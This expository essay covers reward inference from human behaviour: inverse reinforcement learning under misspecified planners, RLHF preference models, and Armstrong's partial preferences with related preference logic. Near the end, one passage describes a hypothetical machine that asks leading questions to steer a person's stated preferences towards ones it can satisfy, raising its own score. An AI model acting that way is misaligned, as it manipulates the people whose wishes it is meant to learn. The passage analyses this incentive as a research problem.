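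The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents. One was perfect, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. Shah and colleagues measured what share of the maximum reward a machine would collect if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards. They also moved the walls and measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action in the new layout.

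| Method | Reward, average of twelve agents | Reward, perfect agent | Correct predictions, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner, most rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

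The last row of the table shows the impossibility result in an experiment. Without an assumption about the demonstrator's competence, the network predicted the perfect agent's actions better than the other four methods did, even on maps with new walls, but the rewards it inferred were the worst of the five and almost useless.

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but it lost some accuracy because a neural network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, the score for the rewards inferred for the perfect agent rose to 98.1%, but the score for the noisy version of the same agent fell to 8.7% because the exact planner did not account for that kind of noise. They concluded that researchers would need to compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

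A bias can help an observer learn what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who can approach one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows she is an optimist learns her preference from this, and so does one who thinks she is rational, but the second observer misjudges how much she minds the hole.

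### When the assumption is wrong

Real people fit none of these planners exactly, so it matters how much harm assuming a slightly wrong planner does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) gave an exact condition for when it does none. Suppose the observer assumes the planner $p$, but the person's planner is $q$ and her reward function is $R$. With unlimited data, the observer finds some reward function $R'$ for which $p(R') = q(R)$. The wrong assumption is harmless if every such $R'$ is equivalent to $R$, for example by ranking all policies in the same order.

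As long as $p$ would cause no trouble if it were true, the mistake is harmless exactly when

$$q(R) = p(t(R))$$

for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave as the assumed planner would with an equivalent set of rewards. Skalse and Abate also proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between outcomes at the same average, or by multiplication by a positive number.

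Ruth's case shows what the condition permits. If the observer assumes $\beta = 5$ and her true $\beta$ is 10, she behaves as the assumed planner would with all her rewards doubled. Doubling the rewards doesn't change their ranking, so the mistake is harmless. If her true $\beta$ is −5, her drink orders look like those of a noisily rational person with the opposite tastes, so the observer infers the reverse of her preferences.

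An observer who misjudges how far ahead she looks also infers the wrong reward function. She buys the day ticket most often, so if the observer assumes she is a far-sighted, noisily rational planner, any reward function that fits her behaviour makes the day ticket the best purchase. But if she wants to save money and only fails to look ahead, the pass is best under her true reward function. The inferred reward function therefore cannot be equivalent to the true one, and watching her for longer will only make the observer more confident in it.

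By this definition a planner either passes or fails, even if the failure does almost no harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the degree of failure. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had already asked whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the reward, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measured the planner's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same.

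When actions can vary continuously, a small error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observations and any assumed planner, there is a possible true planner that differs from the assumed one by as little as you like, in every situation and for every reward function. Yet with that true planner, the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

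Suppose Ruth can pour any amount of milk into her tea, and an observer sees her pour 31.4 millilitres. He assumes noisy rationality and concludes that she likes a moderate amount. But people who like almost no milk might have an irrational tendency to pour amounts very close to 31.4 millilitres. The range is so narrow that this tendency barely changes their overall probabilities, so the assumed planner is nearly right about them. Yet it is badly wrong about the amount he saw, which would then be strong evidence that Ruth likes almost no milk.

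Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the planner has to go wrong at exactly the observed actions. Their second result excludes them by assuming that both planners are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

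$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between the two planners)},$$

where $c > 0$ measures how strong the log-concavity is. The average runs over the situations the person actually visits and uses only her true reward function, so the observer pays nothing for being wrong about situations that never arise.

The bound guarantees that a better account of people leads to a tighter limit on the error, but it can be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

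$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, this comes to 20. If $c$ is 1, the squared error in the reward is at most 40. For two rewards between −1 and 1 it could never exceed 8 anyway, so the guarantee is empty.

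Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In simple mazes and the game Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the planner, without sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred rewards improved as they moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards this human policy.

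The experiments tested only a narrow kind of error, though. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed, but the observer could not conclude that they wanted to crash, because every reward function it could consider had them trying to land somewhere. The theorems likewise assume that the data would single out one reward function if the planner were known. Hong and colleagues therefore measure what happens after other assumptions have ruled out the reversed pair.

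### The preference models behind human feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning mostly starts from demonstrations. Developers of large language models more often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare two pieces of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. Developers then train the model to earn that reward. The algorithm needs a *preference model*, a formula for how a person's rewards lead to her answers. A preference model is a planner for the special case where the only action is choosing between two options.

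The usual preference model, called *partial return*, assumes people are noisily rational about the total reward within each piece. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, revised April 2026) compares it with two alternatives. Under the *regret* model, people judge each piece by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. Under the *change-in-expected-return* model, they judge it by the rewards it contains plus the improvement in prospects from its start to its end.

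In one of their games, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, and a person compares two clips of three moves each. In the first, it drives away from the goal and collects two coins. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal.

| | Coins | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
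| Points within the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible score from where the clip ends | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible total, counting the clip | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The person picks the coins 88% of the time under the partial return model, but picks the drive towards the goal 98% of the time under the regret model. If her answers follow regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that the drive contains more reward than the clip with the coins. It may then infer that coins are bad, or that squares near the goal are rewarding in themselves.

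The two alternative models agree here because the game involves no chance. They can disagree when a good decision turns out badly by chance, since regret depends only on the decision. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and others found in a 2022 study that regret fitted people's actual comparisons better than partial return did and led to better reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference mostly disappears for language models, because people usually compare single answers rather than sequences of decisions. They expect it to matter more as developers train these models on longer tasks.

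When a preference model fits people's answers poorly, most researchers try to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tested three ways to change how people turn their rewards into answers.

In the first experiment, they showed people the partial return or regret of each clip. People's answers fitted the chosen model closely, but this is only a proof of concept, since anyone who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function. In the second, they trained people to follow one of the models, which also worked well. But when they asked trained people to apply the training in a new setting, the answers did not fit one of the models, perhaps because the task was too tiring. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

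Other recent work also treats people's answers as dependent on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo and others that treats preference modelling as survey design, which makes a comparison more like an answer in an opinion poll than a reading from an instrument.

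Training people to fit the model is a sensible way to make an assumption about the planner more accurate. In the experiments, the researchers could check the result because the game's rules fixed the true reward function, but they cannot check it this way when people express their own wants. Suppose a developer trains Ruth to judge each month by her total spending, and she starts to rate months with a pass above months with day tickets. She may always have wanted to save and now expresses it better, or the training may have made her care more about money. Her answers would be the same in both cases. The developer doesn't intend to change her wants, but would need a way to measure them separately from her answers to confirm that they hadn't changed.

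### The same tickets under two assumptions

Two careful observers can use these methods on the same unlimited record of Ruth's purchases and still disagree. Suppose she also writes a note every evening telling herself to buy the pass. One observer assumes she is far-sighted and noisily rational, concludes that day tickets are best for her, and attributes the notes to a small reward she gets from writing them. The other allows for hyperbolic discounting, sees the notes as attempts to resist temptation, and concludes that she wants the pass. More data will make each observer's estimate more precise but will not resolve the disagreement.

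They disagree about which of Ruth's actions count as mistakes, and any answer to that is a normative assumption. Every method that recovers more than Theorem 1 allows makes such an assumption, whether in the sign of $\beta$, in the choice to count undiscounted value as the real preference, or in the list of rewards a person might have. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that $\beta$ is positive. Whether Ruth's evening notes should outweigh her morning purchases is much more open to dispute, and the answer determines which ticket a machine should buy for her.

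## What a partial preference is

The two observers who disagree about Ruth's train tickets look only at what she does, but Armstrong proposed looking at what she imagines. When she writes her evening note, she may be imagining next month with a monthly pass in her bag and next month without one, and finding the first better. The weather, her job and her health are the same in both versions, mostly because she isn't thinking about them. Armstrong calls a comparison like this a partial preference.

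### The definition and three examples

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong defined a partial preference as a preference within a person's mental model that contrasts two situations along a single axis, with everything else constant. The model is a *partial model* because it represents only a few features of the world, and the person takes the rest for granted. This definition is his normative assumption, and he thinks it avoids the impossibility result because a mental model is part of what happens inside a person's brain, not part of her behaviour.

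He gives three examples, which fit the definition to different degrees. The clearest is "I wish I was rich", where the axis is wealth and the two situations are being rich and being poor.

"I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged" mixes a preference with a prediction. If the axis is the choice of route, the preference lasts only as long as the person expects a mugger in the alley, and disappears when a police officer walks in. If the axis is being mugged or not, the preference is stable, and the rest of the sentence is a belief about where muggers wait. Armstrong seems to favour the second reading, since he later describes a fear of being mugged that could extend to a general fear of pain, violence and theft. That reading also avoids treating a mistaken belief about the alley as something the person wants.

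In "this is much worse if there are witnesses around", the axis is the presence of witnesses, and "this" is some mishap that happens in both situations. Someone who trips on a stage would rather have no witnesses, but someone who has just pulled a child out of a river may be glad of them. The constant part of a partial model can therefore determine which situation a person prefers.

Armstrong also allows a partial preference to contrast a few situations instead of two. A person might like seeing superhero films with Alan, be willing to go with Beth and refuse to go with Carol. He said in the agenda that this was only a practical convenience, because such a preference can be built out of comparisons between two situations. Six weeks later he decided that the restriction to two was less harmless than he had thought.

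### Walking or running home

The first formal version is in *Partial preferences and models*. Armstrong describes every possible world by a long list of numbers and divides this description into two parts. The *foreground variables* $Y$ are the features the person is comparing. The *background variables* $Z$ are all the others. A foreground value $y$ and a background value $z$ together make up a complete world, which he writes as $y + z$, although nothing is being added in the ordinary sense. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the judgement that

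$$y^+ + z \;\text{ is a better world than }\; y^- + z \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

His example is deciding whether to walk or run home. The foreground might include how tired he is, his future health and how people will look at him as he runs. It might instead be a single variable, such as whether he will be home in time to meet a friend, or whether a monster with teeth is behind him. The background includes Sweden's GDP, the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 space probe, the cosmological constant and the number of people who die of malaria.

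These background facts don't affect his decision as long as they stay within a normal range. But if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head, he would run. $Z$ therefore contains only background values the person would regard as ordinary. Without this restriction, the condition "for every $z$" would rule out nearly every preference people have, because some bizarre circumstance can reverse almost any of them.

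People rarely know where their normal ranges end, and their beliefs about the background are often wrong. Armstrong does not think this matters. Someone may believe that malaria kills thousands of people a year when it kills hundreds of thousands, but neither number affects whether he should run home.

A reader asked whether this just meant that a few causes determine each decision, where the foreground contains the direct causes and the background contains everything else. Armstrong replied that the two ideas are much alike within the normal range but differ outside it. Suppose somebody is filming the walk home, and various moral and immoral groups have bet billions on whether he will run. If he knew this and thought about it, he might choose differently, even though the bets were never part of his model.

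Armstrong also required the foreground and background to vary smoothly, so that small changes in the two could take you from a world to any of its neighbours. Another reader showed that this excludes some clear preferences. Imagine the possible worlds form two Möbius bands, strips of paper with a half twist and their ends glued together, and every world in one band is better than every world in the other. Let the background be the position along the centre of a band. A foreground variable would then have to measure how far a world lies to one side of the centre, but after one trip round the band the two sides have swapped. The definition therefore cannot express a preference for the better band. The reader admitted the example was artificial, but thought a definition meant for AI safety should not depend on possible worlds having a convenient shape.

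### From two values to an ordering

Armstrong abandoned the first version because of a more ordinary preference: the more people smile, the better the world is. A partial preference with two foreground values can express that three smiles are better than two, or that two are better than one, but not both. A person would need a separate partial preference for every extra smile. In a town of 10,000 people, that makes 10,000 partial preferences for what seems to be a single thought.

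In July 2019 he therefore redefined a partial preference as a *preorder*, a relation $\le$ between worlds with two properties. Every world is at least as good as itself, and if $w_1 \le w_2$ and $w_2 \le w_3$, then $w_1 \le w_3$. A world is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. If $w(n,v)$ is a world with $n$ smiling people, and $v$ covers everything else, the preference for smiles is

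$$w(n,v) \le w(m,v) \quad \text{whenever } n \le m.$$

If each possible world has three people, zero to three of them smiling, and is either sunny or rainy, there are eight worlds and 28 pairs of worlds. The preorder ranks the six pairs in which both worlds are sunny and the six in which both are rainy. It leaves the other 16 unranked, so it does not determine whether three smiles in the rain are better than two in the sun.

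Armstrong expected most partial preferences to look like this, with worlds in separate chains and a clear order within each chain. A commenter objected that chains cannot be the only sensible case. Someone may prefer more social connection if everybody's basic needs are met, and a country with a good safety net if she is living in extreme poverty. These preferences produce two unconnected chains, so neither ranks the worlds where basic needs are met above the worlds where she is in extreme poverty. Armstrong replied that she also has a third preference, for having basic needs met over extreme poverty, and that each partial preference is only one part of her overall preferences.

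A preorder can also contain circles. Armstrong's example is someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast. Sydney is then at least as good as Brisbane, Melbourne at least as good as Sydney, and so on through Adelaide, Perth and Darwin back to Brisbane. But by the second property of a preorder, Brisbane is also at least as good as Sydney, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair. So in the preorder all six cities are equally good, even though the person thought each was better than the one before.

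The bigger problem is that preorders allow almost any arrangement of worlds, including convoluted ones that no mental model is likely to produce. Turning such an arrangement into numbers takes a complicated calculation. Armstrong told a reader that preorders could express everything he wanted but were much less intuitive as an account of how people think. He also said that the right definition would have to come from studying how people model things.

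### A map to a slightly worse world

The third version, in Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4: partial preferences, re-re-visited*, keeps the original idea of a single difference between two worlds but lets the person apply it repeatedly. Let $W$ be the finite set of all worlds, each with its whole history, and let $X$ be a part of $W$. A partial preference is a function $l$ that takes each world in $X$ to a different, slightly worse one:

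$$x > l(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For the preference about smiles, $l$ removes one smile and leaves everything else as it was. Applying it again and again to a sunny world with three smiles produces a chain that ends when nobody is smiling:

$$x > l(x) > l^2(x) > l^3(x).$$

Armstrong also gives the example of preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin. Here $l$ replaces the ice cream with the kick. Nothing is left to replace after that, so every chain has just two worlds and the definition reduces to the original one.

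The function must be *injective*, meaning that it never takes two different worlds to the same one. Each world then has at most one world directly above it and at most one directly below it. If you start at a world and keep applying $l$, you either reach a world where $l$ no longer applies or return to one you have already visited. That world must be the one you started from, because any other would have two worlds directly above it. Every partial preference therefore consists of separate chains and circles.

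| Preference | Two foreground values | Preorder | Injective map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream over a kick | yes | yes | yes |
| The more smiles, the better | one step at a time | yes | yes, if only the number of smiles counts |
| Cities get nicer clockwise | one step at a time | only as a tie | yes |
| Apples over both bananas and peaches | as two preferences | yes | as two preferences |
| More people are better, in a village or among the stars | no | yes | yes |

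A reader asked why Armstrong did not define a partial preference as a preorder made up of separate chains and circles. Armstrong agreed that this would be equivalent, but found the map more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in their minds. The two are equivalent for chains, but on a circle only the map records the direction in which the cities get nicer. Armstrong also loses this direction when he attaches numbers to the worlds, because he gives every world on a circle the same number.

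The fruit example in the table comes from another reader. If someone prefers apples to bananas and apples to peaches but has no view about bananas and peaches, $l$ would have to map the world with an apple to two worlds. The reader wondered whether the sentence really contained two partial preferences, which seems the best way to handle it. If someone would be equally happy to go to the cinema with Alan or Beth but not with Carol, $l$ would have to map two worlds to the same one, so this preference also needs to be split in two.

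This second kind of branching also affects the smiles. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are the only people, and we describe a world by who is smiling. Three worlds have one smile and only one has none. An injective map can send only one of the three to the world without smiles. If it sends the world where only Ann smiles, it leaves out the judgement that Ben smiling alone is better than nobody smiling. The map works if the person's model contains only the number of smiles, because the three worlds then count as one. But Armstrong's worlds are complete universes, which specify who is smiling. It would be more natural to apply the map to the incomplete situations a person imagines, and then work out which universes fit them.

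### A village with too many people

The population example shows why Armstrong stopped requiring that the foreground and background can vary independently everywhere. In it, someone thinks a world with $n + 1$ people is better than a world with $n$, other things equal. The foreground is the number of people, and the background is the kind of society they live in. Armstrong considers three backgrounds: an idyllic village, a humanity confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars, with many people living as computer simulations.

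The first definition combines every foreground value with every background. An interstellar civilisation could have a population of $10^{20}$, but a village could not, so combining that population with a village describes no possible world. Limiting the population to a few thousand would avoid the problem, but then the preference would not apply to most of the worlds it is about.

The map $l$ only has to remove one person from a world that already exists. The chain down to zero might start at a few thousand people in the village, at trillions on Earth, and much higher among the stars, so nobody has to decide what a village with $10^{20}$ inhabitants would be like. A preorder would work equally well, since it too can leave impossible worlds unranked. Near any particular world, the number of people and the kind of society can still vary separately, so the original picture of foreground and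 background remains correct for small changes.

### Other things equal

Armstrong ended the first post by asking whether others had already worked out the same idea, and what to search for. One reader suggested laws that hold *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Logicians had been studying preferences of this kind since the 1950s. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a man shopping with his wife tells her that a round table is better than a square one. He means that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that even a cheap round table with a wobbly leg is better than any square one.

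Georg Henrik von Wright tried to capture this in *The Logic of Preference* in 1963. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two things someone compares, and $r$ any statement that mentions neither. Then she prefers $p$ to $q$ exactly when she prefers it both with $r$ and without:

$$(p > q) \;\leftrightarrow\; \big[(p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r)\big] \wedge \big[(p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r)\big].$$

*Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) illustrates this with a raincoat, an umbrella and a pair of boots. Someone prefers her raincoat to her umbrella both when she has her boots and when she doesn't. She may still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without them. This does not contradict her preference for the raincoat, because these two options also differ in whether she has her boots.

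Von Wright also explained preferences in terms of change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). Someone who prefers $p$ to $q$ would rather lose $q$ than $p$ if she has both, would rather gain $p$ than $q$ if she has neither, and would like to exchange $q$ for $p$ if she has only $q$. Armstrong's map similarly describes a preference by a change that makes things worse, such as swapping the ice cream for the kick.

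In the 1990s the computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman gave the idea a simple mathematical form. They divided all possible worlds into groups that are each uniform in every respect meant to stay equal, and compared worlds only within each group. Armstrong's first definition does the same, with one group for each background $z$. Van Benthem and colleagues turned this into a complete logical system in which what must stay equal appears explicitly in each formula.

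A preference can hold "other things being equal" or "other things being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white, except with fish, has a preference that holds under normal conditions. If both glasses come with meat, she wants the red, but if both come with fish, she wants the white, although everything else is equal. Armstrong's partial preferences combine the two readings, so the background has to be normal and the same in both situations.

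A result from van Benthem and colleagues affects how such preferences can be combined. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that she prefers A to C as long as the same things stay equal throughout, apart from some degenerate cases. The inference can fail if those things change from one comparison to the next. Suppose Ruth is comparing four flats of the same size. She scores each by its location and subtracts a point for every €100 of rent.

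| Flat | Location | Monthly rent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 14 | €1,000 | 4 |
| Suburb | 10 | €700 | 3 |
| Village | 9 | €700 | 2 |
| Village | 9 | €400 | 5 |

She prefers the centre to the suburb when comparing flats of equal size, and the suburb to the village when the rent is equal too. But the best of the four is the cheap flat in the village, so she does not prefer the centre to the village at equal size. Partial preferences can have this problem because each belongs to its own mental model and has its own background. Armstrong therefore gives each a weight and adds them up instead of chaining them together.

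### A small network of preferences

Armstrong later noted a similarity between his third definition and conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. In *CP-nets* (2004), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed these networks for programs that recommend products or help people make decisions. Most users can't rank every possible product, but they can say which colour or size they prefer, other things being equal.

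A CP-net contains a node for every variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of the variables pointing to it. In Boutilier and colleagues' smallest example, the variables are the soup and the wine at a dinner, with an arrow from soup to wine:

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
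|---|---|---|
| Soup | none | fish over vegetable |
| Wine | fish soup | white over red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red over white |

To compare two dinners, you change one variable at a time. Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red, by the second line. Fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red, by the first line, because the wine stays the same. Vegetable soup with red is better than vegetable soup with white, by the third. The three lines therefore rank all four dinners:

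$$\text{fish, white} > \text{fish, red} > \text{vegetable, red} > \text{vegetable, white}.$$

The witnesses in Armstrong's example fit into such a network easily, with an arrow from what happened to who saw it.

With more variables, the network leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Boutilier and colleagues add a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. Suppose two dinners both start with vegetable soup, but one has a fish course and red wine and the other has meat and white wine. The first has the better wine for the soup and the second has the better main course. No series of single improvements leads from either dinner to the other, so the network does not rank them. To decide between them, the diner would have to say how much the wine matters compared with the main course, and preferences stated with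 other things being equal never include that information.

The format still saves a lot of effort. Twenty features with two values each make 1,048,576 possible outcomes. If the preference about each feature depends on at most two other features, each table has at most four lines, so the whole network has at most 80.

Armstrong had therefore reinvented much of an existing method for ordering worlds. But a CP-net begins with a user who reports her preferences and names the variables they depend on, while Armstrong wants to find preferences that people have never put into words. A CP-net also ranks every combination of the variables' values, including impossible ones such as a village with $10^{20}$ people, and relies on another part of the program to exclude them.

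### Incomplete preferences

Partial preferences differ from what philosophers and economists call "incomplete preferences". Suppose Ruth has thought hard about a holiday in Norway and one in Rome. She prefers neither, but she doesn't find them equally good either. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes an argument by Chang that such cases are possible. Suppose the Norway holiday now includes a free boat trip, which Ruth considers a small improvement. If the two holidays had been equally good, the boat trip would make Norway better than Rome. But Ruth still prefers neither, so they were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

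This gap remains after Ruth has considered everything she cares about, whereas the gaps in a partial preference exist because she has considered very little. Her preference for more smiles does not rank three smiles in the rain against two in the sun, but she may answer at once if asked. She may also have clear partial preferences about every aspect of her holiday, preferring Norway for scenery and Rome for food, and still be unable to rank the two destinations. "Partial" therefore means that her model contains little of the world, whether or not her final ranking will have gaps.

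An incomplete ranking of holidays and a partial preference for smiles can both be preorders that leave some pairs unranked, so their mathematical form does not distinguish them. Van Benthem and colleagues do not assume in general that every pair has a ranking. The difference appears when someone combines the preferences. Armstrong fills the gaps in one partial preference with others, aiming for a utility function, which ranks every pair of worlds. If Norway and Rome really are on a par for Ruth, her utility function must rank one above the other or treat them as equal, and on Chang's view both would be wrong.

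Partial preferences also differ from preferences between whole worlds, even though the formal definitions refer to worlds. Someone may prefer running home to walking when he thinks about his health, and a moment later prefer walking when he thinks about how he would look. These preferences would contradict each other if they were final judgements about the same two worlds, but as partial preferences they are compatible because each is a judgement within a different model. The symbol $>$ in Armstrong's third definition therefore has to mean "better within this model".

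### When other things cannot stay equal

If Ruth became rich, her circle of friends might change. This alone is no problem for the definition. Suppose money adds 5 to the value of her life and her old friends add 6.

| | Keeps her old friends | Loses them |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 11 | 5 |
| Poor | 6 | 0 |

In each column it is better to be rich, so she has a partial preference for wealth with her friendships held fixed. She also has one for keeping her friends with her wealth held fixed. If getting rich meant losing her friends, she would go from 6 to 5 and be worse off. She would still have the partial preference for wealth, but her preference for keeping her friends would count against getting rich. To tell whether getting rich would make her better off, we only need to predict what it would do to her friendships.

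The method fails when the person has no separate preferences about the features that change together. A man who prefers red wine to white does not want to drink red wine that is poisoned, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how hard it is to interpret "all else being equal". Poison is easy to hold fixed, because he can imagine either wine with or without it, but taste is harder. If the taste has to stay the same too, he is comparing white wine with white wine dyed red, and he may have no preference between those.

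Smiles raise the same difficulty. When Ruth thinks that more smiles make a better world, she presumably pictures the smiling people as happy. If their happiness must stay the same as smiles are added, the extra smiles express no extra happiness, and a machine that followed this reading would fill the world with such smiles. If their happiness may change along with the smiles, it belongs in the foreground, and her preference is at least partly about happiness. In ordinary life both readings lead to much the same choices, because smiling and being happy usually go together.

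Von Wright's principle doesn't help to choose between the readings, because it applies to any statement $r$ that does not occur in the wording of $p$ or $q$. "Ben is happy" does not occur in "Ben is smiling", so the principle would hold his happiness fixed. The limit on $r$ is still necessary, because if $r$ were $q$ itself, one of the comparisons would be with a world in which $q$ is both true and false.

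Moving everything that changes into the foreground works well when few things change. For walking or running home, the foreground then contains only tiredness, arrival time and the looks of passers-by. But becoming rich might change where Ruth lives, what she does all day and whom she trusts. If all of this goes into the foreground, little remains in the background, and the partial preference becomes a preference between whole worlds, which she has never formed.

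Logicians have mostly let the user of the logic decide what must stay equal. In Doyle and Wellman's version, the choice can depend on what someone is comparing. Liu argues in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference* that a plain list of things to hold equal needs more structure. Van Benthem and colleagues proved that their axioms are complete only for finite lists. Seligman and Girard (2011) extended the work to part of the logic with infinite lists in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, but the general infinite case is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

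Armstrong puts the preference in a person's head, which gives him an answer that was not available to the logicians. The things that stay equal are those her own model leaves unchanged when she imagines the alternative. If Ruth pictures herself with a million euros at the same café table with the same friends, her friendships are in the background, but if she pictures a villa full of strangers, her friendships are in the foreground. Which things stay equal is then a question about psychology rather than logic, and in many cases it will have an answer.

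But mental pictures are often too vague to determine Armstrong's map, which assigns exactly one world in which Ruth is poor to each world in which she is rich. Ruth may think "I wish I was rich" without imagining her friends at all. Several worlds in which she is poor would then fit what she has in mind, some with her present friends and some with others. An observer could ask her which she meant, but if she had never considered it, her answer would be a new thought prompted by the question, and a differently worded question might have prompted a different answer.

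## Which partial preferences a person has

Ruth may never have thought about most of the things she could have a preference about, such as what would happen to her friends if she became rich. When she is choosing a drink, she has one mental model in mind and perhaps a few others in the background, but none that covers music, politics or the rights of Neanderthals. Recording her thoughts for a week would reveal more partial preferences, but nowhere near enough to rank whole worlds. Armstrong therefore also counts the preferences she would form if something made her think about a subject.

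### Questions nobody has asked yet

Armstrong set out this idea in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. While writing it, he was thinking about how to explain himself, not about his taste in music, but he could have answered a question about music at once. He compares such answers to a translator's knowledge of a language, which she cannot list in full but can use as soon as she sees a sentence.

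In his formal version, a mental model contains properties, and a state $S$ fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. Someone gossiping about four friends might keep track of which of the six possible couples are sleeping together, and of what each friend believes about the three couples among the others, which makes 6 + 12 = 18 properties. Suppose the rumour is that Xavier is sleeping with Yasmin, but Adam doesn't realise it and wrongly thinks Yasmin is sleeping with Zoe. This fixes four properties and leaves 14 open. The person's judgement is a number $J(S_1,S_2)$, which is positive if she finds $S_1$ better than $S_2$ and larger the more strongly she feels about it, with $J(S_2,S_1) = -J(S_1,S_2)$. If $S_2$ is the rumour and $S_1$ is the same situation without Adam's mistake about Zoe, someone who values honesty will give $J(S_1,S_2)$ a positive value.

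A *one-step hypothetical* $h$ is a brief event that makes a person use a model and pass judgement within it, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. She doesn't have to answer, only to think. Her basic preferences are then all the judgements in the map

$$h \mapsto \big(S_1,\, S_2,\, J(S_1,S_2)\big),$$

where $h$ can be any brief event that might come first in, say, the coming week. Nobody could carry out all these experiments, because after the first one Ruth would already have had a question put to her. A machine would have to estimate the map.

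The situation in the question can be strange, as long as it needs little explanation. Armstrong accepts "Imagine that you and your family are in space" and the question of whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He also allows questions about heaven and hell or conscious plants, though he would give the answers less weight.

Armstrong excludes long descriptions because they could change the opinion they are meant to reveal. An hour's talk about Neanderthals might leave Ruth with a well-informed view or with the speaker's view, and she might not be able to tell which. He describes his method as a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to give people what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but he asks only what Ruth would think when she first meets a problem.

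### A questioner with something to gain

Suppose a machine's score depends on how well it satisfies the preferences it has inferred, and it can give a tea-drinker 90% of what she wants but a coffee-drinker only 60%. It will score higher if Ruth turns out to be a tea-drinker, so it has an incentive to ask leading questions, such as whether she would like something warm and soothing. Each further question is another chance to influence her, and Armstrong warns that longer interaction can create more extreme preferences. Keeping the questions short limits the machine's influence, but it can still raise its score by steering her towards tea. To remove that incentive, Armstrong relies on separate work on learning processes that a machine cannot influence to its advantage.

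Even a questioner with nothing to gain has to choose when to ask and how to word the question. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone in many different ways what he would pay for a small violin. His answers are scattered around an average of about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening. They also change when the question describes the violin as "handmade", which it is. An observer could take the average, correct it for having too few evening answers, or decide that one time of day represents the man better than the others.

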